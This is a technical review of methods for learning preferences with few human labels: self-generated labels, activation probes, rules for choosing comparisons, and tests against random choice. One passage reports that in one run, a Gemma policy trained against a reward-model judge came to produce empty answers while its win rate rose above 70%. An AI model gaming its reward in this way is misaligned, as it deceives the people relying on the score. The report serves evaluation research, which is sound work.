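Mistral 7B, trained with the new method on 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single answers, reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. The best competing method reached 18.2% with the same labels and 19.1% with ten times as many. But the paper's claim that its method consistently beats every competitor is too strong, because with Llama 3 8B and 1% of the labels it scored 14.8%, while self-training in the style of He and colleagues scored 14.9%.

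One of the paper's examples suggests that the new policy may have learned good formatting from the unlabelled text itself, regardless of the quality of the inferred labels. When asked how to sew on a button, a competing model wrote two vague sentences, while the new policy gave a numbered guide much like an answer in the unlabelled text.

A single cutoff also assumes that scores are comparable between questions, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one question, and 1 and 0 on another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any cutoff puts at least one answer on the wrong side. *PerSPL* therefore penalises each pair's average score for moving away from zero. This would change the scores in both pairs to 0.5 and −0.5, so a cutoff of zero would classify all four answers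 correctly.

PerSPL learns the preferences of individual people from 9 to 150 comparisons each. It calibrates the scores separately for each person, so the same answer can be labelled a winner for one person and a loser for another. Suppose someone's rejected answers scored −2, −1 and 1, and their chosen answers scored 0, 2 and 3. PerSPL fits a curve, which never falls as the score rises, to estimate the chance that this person would choose an answer. The chance is 0% for scores up to −1, 50% from 0 to 1, and 100% from 2 upwards. With a threshold of 80%, an unlabelled answer scoring 2.5 becomes a winner for this person, and one scoring 0.5 gets no label.

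In this example, the 100% is based on two answers. The method also fits the curve to the comparisons that trained the reward model, and scores usually separate those more cleanly than new ones. Its confidence is therefore likely to be too high. This may explain why overall accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 percentage points when the researchers changed the threshold from 50% to 90%.

On Chatbot Arena, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers, accuracy was 83.0% with 25 comparisons per person, compared with 81.3% for the strongest competitor. Xu and colleagues also measured the effect of the inferred labels alone on two other datasets. For people whose comparisons had helped train the shared model, these labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the adjustment to average scores and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the adjustment. For new people, the gain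 was between 0 and 0.6 points, and in three of four settings it could have been due to chance.

### A probe trained on 500 pairs

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word fragment into a list of numbers called activations. The small model that Galatolo and Beloucif trained on 500 labelled pairs predicts preferences from these numbers. They run the labelled answers through a language model and record the activations at each answer's last word fragment, in three layers just past the middle. They then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that gives the probability that an answer was chosen. The probe is the simplest kind of reward model, attached to the middle of the network instead of its end.

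Training the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. The probe then scores both answers in each unlabelled pair, and the researchers label the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then train a policy on these labels with DPO or a similar method.

They tested the probe on three datasets, HH-RLHF, Nectar and UltraFeedback, and compared it with two alternatives. The first was AI self-judging, in which the model uses a rubric to pick the better answer, without any training on the 500 pairs. The second was the language model fine-tuned as a classifier on those pairs.

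| Model | Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | probe | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | fine-tuned classifier | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | self-judging | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | probe | 61.5% | 79.0% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | self-judging | 48.7% | 66.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | probe | 58.2% | 77.7% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | self-judging | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
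| Qwen 3 14B | self-judging | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The smallest model can't judge answers when asked, even though its activations contain information about which one is better. A larger model often does better without a probe. Gemma's own judgments clearly beat its probe on Nectar and matched it on UltraFeedback, without using any human labels. But the labels in those two datasets came from GPT-4, so high scores there measure agreement with another AI model. On HH-RLHF, the only one of the three datasets with human labels, the models' own judgments were never clearly better than chance.

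Like PerSPL, the probe has trouble with single answers. It is 5 to 15 points less accurate when it classifies one answer alone than when it compares two answers to the same question. Its confidence is also poorly calibrated. Filtering by confidence removed many labels and improved the rest only slightly, so Galatolo and Beloucif label every pair. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, most errors occurred when the two answers were about equally long. The researchers suggest these pairs are the most subjective, but the probe may also be relying on length.

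### How many human labels the probe replaces

To test the probe's labels, the researchers used DPO on HH-RLHF to train one policy on 50,000 of them and others directly on increasing numbers of human labels. The probe itself was always trained on 500 human labels. An AI judge compared the probe-trained policy's answers to 500 questions with those of each other policy. The table shows the probe-trained policy's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

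| Model | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 | −34.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 | −43.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.0 | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 | −27.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 | −36.8 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 | −46.0 |

With 500 questions, a difference of less than about seven points could be due to chance. At equal budgets, the probe was therefore clearly ahead for two models and roughly level for the other three. Its largest lead is 11.2 points in the paper's text, but the paper's table implies 18.4. Against 1,000 human labels, the probe performed about equally well, and against 2,500 it did worse every time. In this test, 500 human labels with the probe were roughly as effective as 1,000 without it, and certainly less effective than 2,500. That is a useful saving,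 but much smaller than the hundredfold reduction in the paper's conclusion.

The result is further evidence that the probe isn't close to the human ceiling on HH-RLHF. The probes reached 57.7% to 61.5%, which is at least 1.5 points and perhaps as many as 18 below the ceiling, given the range of 63% to 75.5% derived earlier. A probe at the ceiling would produce cleaner labels than any one annotator, and 50,000 of them should easily beat 2,500 ordinary human labels.

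The claim that probe labels can compete with 50 to 100 times as many human labels depends largely on results with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to avoid overfitting. On HH-RLHF, IPO with probe labels beat IPO with all 50,000 human labels for three of the five models. With DPO and two other methods, the human labels won in all fifteen tests, excluding ties. The paper reports wins and ties together, which makes the probe look more competitive.

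IPO's results on the other datasets are hard to credit to the probe. The researchers also trained policies on random labels, and on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO with random labels beat IPO with probe labels in all ten tests. Since labels with no information about preferences did better than the probe's labels, a win over the original labels may only mean that the original labels made IPO training go wrong.

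Four people also judged about 250 pairs of outputs, roughly 40 for each of six match-ups. In both DPO match-ups against the full set of human labels, they agreed with the AI judge that the policy trained on the human labels was better. With IPO on Llama 3.2 3B, they preferred the probe-trained policy to the random one by 53% to 26%, whereas the AI judge favoured the random one by 54% to 28%. The paper nevertheless reports that people and the AI judge favoured the same policy in all six match-ups.

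When labels are unreliable, label smoothing helps DPO more than filtering the labels does. Smoothing makes the training treat each label as having a fixed chance of being wrong. On Qwen 3 0.6B, whose probe is wrong on about 42% of pairs, smoothing of 0.4 reduced how often the resulting policy lost to the one trained on human labels from 63% to 33%. Most of those losses became ties, and wins rose from 17% to 25%.

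### What self-generated labels can add

A model computes its labels from the human labels, its earlier training and the unlabelled items, so its labels contain no new answers from the person whose preferences it is learning. Any improvement has to come from what the model learned in pretraining, from patterns in the unlabelled items, or from using the model's labels to train something that the original answers couldn't train well.

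An artificial test by Lee and colleagues shows how much of a model's accuracy can come from sources other than the labels. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to prefer short words to long ones, then swapped the winner and loser in half of the labelled pairs. With ten pairs, five of them swapped, the labels gave no information about which words to prefer, but the model still chose correctly 76% of the time. With 100 such pairs, its accuracy fell to 56%. The labels can't have been the source of the model's accuracy, but GPT-2 may already have given short, common words higher scores, or the choice of unlabelled examples may have favoured them.

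Pretraining probably explains much of the probe's accuracy too. To check that the model hadn't just memorised the labels, Galatolo and Beloucif used Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, and the probe still reached 78%. General knowledge about good answers is less helpful for predicting the preferences of people whose tastes differ from the mainstream.

Unlabelled items help when they form groups. Suppose answers fall into two clusters, one terse and one chatty, and a person has labelled three answers in each. The labels alone leave the boundary uncertain, but the unlabelled answers show a gap between the clusters where the boundary could reasonably go. The unlabelled items also have to resemble the ones the model will judge. Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated people, deliberately reversing a fifth of the labels. Unlabelled answers raised accuracy by 3.2 points when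 they came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but by only 0.7 points when they came entirely from different models.

The third source of improvement is using the probe's judgments to train a policy that writes answers. A probe can rank two answers but can't write one, and 500 pairs give a policy few examples to learn from. With the probe's labels, the policy can train on 50,000 pairs using the same preferences. But a policy can also change simply because it trains on more text, and the runs with random labels help separate the two effects.

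On HH-RLHF, DPO with probe labels beat the starting policy by 10 to 52 points, but its margin over DPO with random labels ranged from −3 to +7. Much of the improvement over the starting policy may therefore not have come from the preference information in the labels. On Nectar, where the probes label at least three quarters of pairs correctly, the margin over random labels reached 19 points for Qwen 3 14B and 29 for Llama 3.2 3B.

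## Rules for choosing which comparisons to ask

A model can only infer labels from the human labels it has learned from, so a developer who can collect only 500 answers has to choose which 500 pairs to show people. Developers usually choose pairs in rounds. In each round, a query rule scores every unlabelled pair based on the current reward model's predictions, people label the highest-scoring pairs, and the developer retrains the model.

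### Asking where the prediction is closest to 50%

The simplest rule picks the pairs with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. If p is the model's probability that a person prefers item A, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the reward model's prediction is 1 bit when it gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.47 bits when it gives one response a 90% chance, and zero when it is certain, so the rule picks the pairs closest to 50%. It needs only one reward model and almost no extra computation.

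The entropy rule doesn't distinguish the goldfish poems from the tax memos. After 100 readers have split evenly over the poems, the entropy is still at its maximum, so the rule keeps sending people similar pairs. It also gives the top score to a pair made of two copies of the same item.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, has the same flaw. Volume removal is designed to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. With two options, its score depends only on how close the average prediction is to 50%, so it ranks pairs exactly as entropy does. In one example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. The rule picks 4.9 against 5.1 because the answer would cut the range in half, even though nobody could see the difference between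 the two speeds.

### Asking where plausible models disagree

A developer can better estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. The models may disagree on pairs where the labels don't determine the answer, but should agree on the rest. The ensemble rule picks the pairs with the most disagreement, measured by the models' votes or by the variance of their probabilities.

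Expected information gain uses the same predictions but subtracts the noise in people's answers:

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Canal and colleagues used the same calculation to locate ideal points. Here, the second term is the unpredictability that would remain if we knew which model was right. The table applies the rules to three pairs, using predictions from five models.

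| Pair | Probability that A wins | Entropy | Votes for A | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish poems | 48%, 49%, 51%, 51%, 52% | 1.00 | 3 of 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 bits |
| Tax memos | 5%, 5%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.98 | 3 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 bits |
| An obvious pair | 93%, 94%, 95%, 96%, 97% | 0.29 | 5 of 5 | 0.0002 | 0.003 bits |

Entropy ranks the poems first. Votes can't separate the poems from the memos, because tiny differences around 50% split the models three to two. Variance and information gain both rank the memos first, but they differ on the other two pairs. Those pairs have the same variance, but an answer about the obvious pair would give about five times as much information because it is less noisy.

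In the original 2017 version of RLHF, researchers used ensemble disagreement to choose comparisons. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) call this a crude approximation to information gain, and note that the 2017 researchers found it worsened performance on some tasks. Ensembles also take a lot of compute, so developers often train only five models. If all five start from the same pretrained language model, they may share its mistakes and agree on a wrong answer.

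Information gain also needs a set of plausible models, and its usefulness depends on the quality of that set. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested information gain, entropy and disagreement, each with five ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random questions with all five. The experiments used simulated robot tasks and labels computed from the true reward, with some deliberate errors.

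### Counting information about the weights

Optimal design, an older idea from statistics, measures how precisely a set of answers would determine the model's weights. It applies directly to reward models that score items with a weighted sum. As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting such a model to comparisons is a logistic regression on differences between features. If x is A's features minus B's, one answer contributes this much Fisher information:

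p(1 − p) xxᵀ

With one feature, this is p(1 − p)x². With several features, xxᵀ is a matrix of the products of every two entries in x. Adding up p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all the chosen pairs gives the Fisher information matrix, whose inverse approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

Suppose we know how much a tenant cares about rent and want to learn how much they care about commuting. Two flats differ by one unit of commuting time, and the rents differ by just enough to make the tenant indifferent. Here p is 0.5 and x is 1, so an answer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25. Two other flats have the same rent but differ by three units of commuting time, and the tenant picks the one with the shorter commute 90% of the time. That answer contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 3² = 0.81. The second answer is easier to predict, but it provides about three times as much information about the commuting weight.

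Once the gap is large enough, widening it further reduces the information. At six units, the tenant would choose the closer flat 98.8% of the time and the contribution drops to 0.43. At nine units, it is 0.11. When only one weight is unknown and any gap is available, the most informative pair is one where one option is predicted to be chosen about 92% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares the extreme cases to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

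When several weights are unknown, the most useful pairs are often large trade-offs. Suppose £100 of rent changes a flat's score by 1 for another tenant, and our best guess is that they would pay £10 to save a minute of commuting. We could ask them to choose between saving £10 and saving one minute, or between saving £600 and saving an hour. The model predicts 50% for both pairs, so they have the same entropy. But x is 60 times as large in the second pair, which makes its Fisher information 3,600 times as large. If the tenant would really pay £12 a minute, they would choose the shorter commute about half the time in the first pair and 77% of the time in the second.

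A rule based on Fisher information needs features that capture what people care about, since the calculated information would otherwise be meaningless. It also needs a reasonable estimate of p, which is hard to get from the first few labels. Reward models built on language models have many layers, so Shen and colleagues apply the formula to the inputs of the last layer, where the score is a weighted sum. These features change whenever the developer retrains the earlier layers.

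### Why a batch needs variety

Developers usually collect many labels before they retrain. If a rule scores each pair separately, the top 125 pairs could all be about the same point of tax law, and the first few answers would make the rest redundant.

D-optimal design avoids this by scoring the whole batch by the determinant of its Fisher information matrix. In the simplest case, this is the product of the information about each weight. The commuting pair contributes 0.81, so asking about it twice gives 1.62 for commuting but 0 for street noise, and the determinant is 1.62 × 0 = 0. Replacing one of the two questions with a pair that contributes 0.25 about noise raises the determinant to 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.2.

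A basic D-optimal rule gives the goldfish poems the same score however many people have already compared them. Shen and colleagues also tested a "past-aware" version, which adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant. Another question about a well-measured trade-off then adds little to the score. If the remaining uncertainty about the weights follows a bell curve, choosing a batch this way is closely related to maximising the information gain of the whole batch.

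There are too many ways to pick 125 pairs from 20,000 to find the best batch exactly. Shen and colleagues therefore start with all the candidates, calculate how much the determinant depends on each one, and keep those with the largest effect. This favours unusual pairs but protects less well against duplicates, because two identical candidates have identical effects and can both end up in the batch.

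The researchers compared eight methods on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two D-optimal rules gave the best and most stable results. Both improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, perhaps because this reduced duplicates. BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch, was less stable. However, another reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment shows only how well each rule recovers one consistent set of scores. It didn't test how the rules would cope with annotators who are careless or disagree with each other.

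### Asking only until the winner is clear

D-optimal design chooses questions that help estimate every weight precisely, but sometimes we only need to know which item in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use this to ask fewer questions. Suppose the model estimates that item A outscores item B by 3, give or take 2, in one pair, and by 0.2, give or take 0.5, in another. A rule based only on interval width would ask about the first pair, even though A is already clearly better there, by at least 1, while either item could still be better in the second.

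Zhao and Jun's greedy rule asks about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − |estimated difference|

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the rule picks the second. They prove that the saving can be large, using an example in which each of d pairs tests a different feature and every score difference is 1 except one, which is a small value ε. A rule based on width needs about d/ε² labels, because it measures every pair as precisely as the hardest one requires. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

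They also give a more elaborate algorithm with what they believe is the first instance-dependent guarantee for this problem, meaning that the number of labels depends on how difficult the particular pairs are. The main quantity in the guarantee is

ρ* = min over allocations of the largest value of xᵀI⁻¹x / (score difference)²

An allocation sets the share of questions each pair gets, I is the average Fisher information per question, and the maximum is over all pairs. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's score difference would be. If no pair splits more unevenly than 90% to 10%, ρ* is at most 1.4 times the matching quantity in a lower bound that applies to every equally reliable method.

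The guarantee requires far more labels than is practical. The algorithm starts with a warm-up phase that, according to its formula, needs more than six million labels for ten features, 100 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and no pair in which one option is chosen more than 90% of the time. The greedy rule has no warm-up phase, but it also lacks the general guarantee.

Both methods aim to get every pair right, so they need very many comparisons for near-ties. For a single pair on its own, ρ* is about 2.3 if people prefer A 90% of the time and about 2,500 if they prefer it 51% of the time. A developer who follows the theory to the end would spend most of the budget on pairs like the goldfish poems. With a limited budget, it makes sense to stop asking about a pair once its score difference is known to be small.

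### Tracking uncertainty cheaply

Calculating information gain requires many plausible models, and training each one separately is slow. Cercola and colleagues train a single model and estimate the uncertainty only in its last layer, which has about 512 weights in their language-model setup. They measure how sharply the training loss rises as these weights move away from their best values. In a direction where the loss barely rises, many different weights fit the answers almost equally well. For a Bradley–Terry model, the curvature of the loss is essentially the Fisher information matrix again. The method can't detect uncertainty in the earlier layers.

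Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, covers the whole network but lets it vary in only 200 directions. Their reward models have only two hidden layers of 64 units each, but the connections between those layers alone have 4,096 weights. A full table of how the errors in these weights are related would have nearly 17 million entries, compared with 40,000 for 200 directions.

To find the directions, the researchers train the model briefly on eight labelled pairs and record how its weights move. They then keep a best estimate of the position along each direction and its uncertainty. An extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates both after every answer without going back over earlier ones. The estimate moves in proportion to the gap between the answer and the prediction, and it moves furthest in directions that are still uncertain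 and that affect the predicted answer. To choose the next question, the researchers draw 100 sets of weights from the current range of uncertainty and calculate the information gain of each candidate pair.

Across 12 robot tasks with 60 questions each, PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models and predicted held-out preferences better. The advantage may have come mostly from the way it learns, since choosing questions by information gain wasn't significantly better than choosing them at random. It is also sensitive to its noise settings. None of the five methods did well on labels from a crowd, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to conflicting preferences. PreferenceEKF assumes a single best set of weights with uncertainty around it, so it can't represent two groups that want opposite things. The researchers don't know whether it would work for reward models the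 size of a language model.

### Accurate scores and good behaviour

A developer usually wants a reward model in order to train a policy, and some errors in the scores don't affect the policy. If every flat on the market is a short walk from the tenant's office, the exact value of a shorter commute won't change which flat they should rent, but a rule that maximises information gain might still select questions about it. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore group reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, and choose questions only to distinguish between groups. They report better results than with ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

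The two goals can also favour different pairs. Suppose a reward model can identify the best of three answers but can't rank the other two. A system that generates all three and shows only the best doesn't need to rank the others. Zhao and Jun argue that alignment needs these finer distinctions, although they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model. Reinforcement learning gives their view some support, since a policy that starts out writing mediocre answers has to learn which of them are better.

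Cercola and colleagues focus comparisons on the best candidates. Their rule pairs a high-scoring item with a rival chosen partly for its score and partly for how uncertain the result of the comparison would be. If the rule ignored uncertainty, an item that the model undervalues might never be compared again. On a standard mathematical test function, weighting score and uncertainty equally found the optimum with the fewest questions.

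In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the methods produced different reward models, but the policies trained on them all performed similarly, close to or slightly below a policy trained on the true reward. A small improvement in predicting preferences may therefore not help the developer, at least in tasks like these.

### Whether informative questions are harder for people

The formulas count every answer as one label, but some comparisons take people longer than others. The standard explanation in psychology is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. As *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, a stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so the person decides sooner.

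Studies suggest that people answer more slowly when they value the two options about equally. In an economics experiment on altruism, *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people took longest where a model of their choices predicted indifference. *Exploring Perceived Vulnerability of Pedestrians* (2023) reports an average of 2.83 seconds for comparing a man and a woman who both used canes, and 0.47 seconds for comparing a woman in a wheelchair with a woman carrying nothing. These are the slowest and fastest of many pairs, and individual times varied a lot, so the sixfold difference probably overstates the usual effect. When people compare long chatbot answers or legal documents, reading takes much longer than these few seconds of hesitation.

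Close pairs should also get less consistent answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two independent answers agree half the time when each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, and 82% of the time when one option has a 90% chance. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of people.

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether a query rule can avoid hard questions. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and twelve people answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, they answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, they also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs with information gain and preferred the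 final behaviour learned with it. Volume removal ranks pairs the same way entropy does, so this is fairly direct evidence against using entropy alone. The study was small, though, and it measured how easy the questions felt without checking whether people would give the same answers again.

Information gain favors easier questions because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. In the ideal question, the model can't predict the answer but the person has no doubt, as with the tax memos. The rule relies on the formula for human choice being right. A tenant may find it hard to weigh £600 against an hour of commuting even if the formula predicts a clear preference. Shen and colleagues found that comparing answers to different prompts made all their rules more efficient, but a reward model made those comparisons, and a person might struggle to say whether an explanation of tax law is better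 than a recipe for soup.

Bıyık and colleagues allow for such difficulties by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain. The penalty could reflect how long the question takes to answer. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), response times also add information about how strong a preference is, mainly when the preference is strong. A quick answer suggests a large difference in scores, so an easy comparison can provide more information than its label alone.

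## How much query choice saves over random choice

A query rule is only useful if it beats the random baseline, in which people label randomly chosen pairs. Random choice takes almost no computing, and a developer can prepare all the questions in advance. To test a rule, researchers either give both methods the same number of labels and compare the results, or count the labels each needs to reach the same result. Reported savings range from none to more than 80% of the labels. In nearly all of these tests, a computer program answered the questions instead of a person.

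### Ranking items and training reward models

One of the largest savings comes from Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's simulation of 100 items, which tested how well different methods recovered the items' hidden scores. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, builds on the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs players with similar results so far. It favours pairs with a predicted probability near 50%, as the entropy rule does, and despite its name, it doesn't subtract the noise in people's answers.

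The baseline fits Bradley–Terry scores to answers about random pairs. It needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain, which used fewer than 2,500 on average. From this, the researchers put the saving at about 86%. But 17,500 comparisons are enough to ask about every pair three and a half times, and few developers need a ranking that precise. With about 550 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain still beat the baseline, but a mixed method that began with random pairs and switched to Swiss rounds did worse than the baseline.

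Close pairs are useful in this simulation because items with similar scores are the hardest to put in order, and repeated answers average out the noise. But the items have no features, so the answers can't help anyone judge a new item, whereas a reward model has to judge responses it has never seen.

Shen and colleagues tested that ability by comparing eight methods, including random choice. For training, they used 40,000 prompts with ten answers each, and a reward model labelled 125 to 1,000 pairs per round in place of annotators. On 2,000 new prompts with 500 answers each, they checked how well the trained model ranked the answers and how good its top choice was. The two D-optimal rules beat random choice on both measures, but Shen and colleagues presented the results as curves and did not estimate how many labels the rules saved.

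### Looking for large differences in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report that with query choice, training a policy can take a sixth as many labels. They had 30 open language models answer each of about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A query rule then picked two of the 30 answers to each prompt for comparison. Another language model, the judge, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won.

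Their two new rules are meant to find pairs that differ greatly in quality, using score estimates from an ensemble. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws one plausible set of scores and picks the best answer, then draws another set and picks the worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in scores. Suppose answers A, B and C have estimated scores of 2 ± 1, 0 ± 0.5 and 0.5 ± 2. A could beat B by up to 3.5 and C by up to 4.5, so DeltaUCB compares A with C, even though B has the lowest estimate.

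The researchers used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column is an average over four benchmarks.

| How the method picks two answers | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
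| Two answers that may be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large model against small model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain comparison was worse than random choice for the policy and no better for the reward model. Looking for the best answers was worse for both, because it pairs strong answers that leave little difference to learn from.

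Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave a better policy than training on 60,000 chosen at random. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels to match a full dataset chosen without a query rule. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice on the policy benchmarks comes from AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge picks the winner. On the other three benchmarks, which cover maths, instruction following and truthfulness, its average lead is 4.7 points, compared with 8.1 across all four.

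The new rules also did well on three other sets of prompts, the largest containing 272,000 prompts, and with two alternatives to DPO. Random choice performed much better with those alternatives than with DPO, but only when it had a lot of labels.

### Choosing pairs for a particular policy

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself to choose the questions. Its rule calculates how training on each pair would change the policy's weights and favours pairs whose effects differ from those of pairs already labelled. This resembles the past-aware D-optimal rule but covers the whole model instead of only the last layer.

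The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, using Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B. In each round, the policy wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the selection rule picked 50 of them. A reward model trained on human labels chose the preferred answer in each selected pair. It also scored the finished policies on 100 prompts.

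ActiveDPO's policies generally scored highest, but in one test the other methods had caught up by the last round. Lin and colleagues explain in a footnote that the choice of method matters less for larger models, and that they would expect all methods to give similar results on very noisy data. Larger models and very noisy data are both common in practice.

An older rule called APLP, which favours pairs with a large predicted margin, did well on Gemma but worse than random choice on Llama 2. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two versions of Gemma on different starting data and then gave each the same three sets of preference labels. The set that helped one version the most helped the other the least. Labels chosen for today's model may therefore be less useful for its successor.

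### A test in which random choice held up

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule based on APLP. The rule first selects the prompts for which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted margin between the two answers. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new answers during training. The budget was 10,000 pairs, with prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

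Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges. In each test, the same judge supplied the labels and determined how often the trained policy beat its starting version. The table compares the average win rates for each judge, calculated from the paper's results.

| Judge | Tests | Tests in which random choice did better | Random choice's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 9 | 7 | 4.5 points |
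| Skywork, a strong reward model | 9 | 4 | −0.5 points |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 0 | −7.5 points |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 7.6 points |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule has little or no benefit. With the GPT-5 judges, it did worse than random choice. In the three tests on their largest model, policies trained on random pairs beat the starting model 53% to 58% of the time. Policies trained on the rule's pairs beat it 49% to 52% of the time, so they were about as good as the starting model.

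A high win rate didn't always mean a good policy. In one run with the Beaver judge, Gemma 2B's answers got shorter until all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%. Another model, trained with DeBERTa, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election. To detect such collapses, the researchers also gave every policy standard tests of general ability.

The rule's one apparent benefit was preventing some collapses. On harmlessness prompts with the Beaver judge, Gemma's test scores fell by an average of 9.6 points with random choice and hardly changed with the rule. However, the random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what we would expect if one of the three runs lost 28 points and the other two almost nothing. Across all 27 tests, the average loss exceeded nine points six times with random choice and three times with the rule. If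 each of those cases reflects a single bad run, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rule was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, about 20 times the 9 seconds for random choice. This matters when an AI judge supplies the labels, but less when people do. If each cycle covers 64 pairs, as the training settings suggest, the rule adds less than three seconds per label, which is less time than a person needs to read two answers. The lack of improvement is a stronger reason not to use the rule.

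Oh and colleagues tested only one query rule, so their results don't rule out others, and they point out that rules designed for variety might behave differently. They also don't know whether the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more. Because they compared policies trained on the full budget, their win rates don't show whether the rule would have helped with only a few hundred labels.

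### Why the results conflict

These experiments used very different pools of candidate answers. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 models of widely varying ability answer each prompt, so a rule could find pairs with a much larger gap in quality than a typical random pair. Oh and colleagues drew all the answers to a prompt from the same policy. They suggest that such answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Another possible explanation is that the answers were too similar for the choice of pairs to matter much.

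Oh and colleagues also argue that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that they need little steering afterwards. This can't be the whole explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues' policy was larger than any that Oh and colleagues used and still benefited greatly from query choice.

How much query choice saves also depends on whether the comparisons train a reward model or a policy. A reward model has to rank many kinds of answers, including close ones, so it benefits from varied comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues attribute random choice's good results for reward models to the variety it provides. A policy can learn a lot from clear contrasts between good and bad answers, even if those contrasts don't teach it to rank two good ones.

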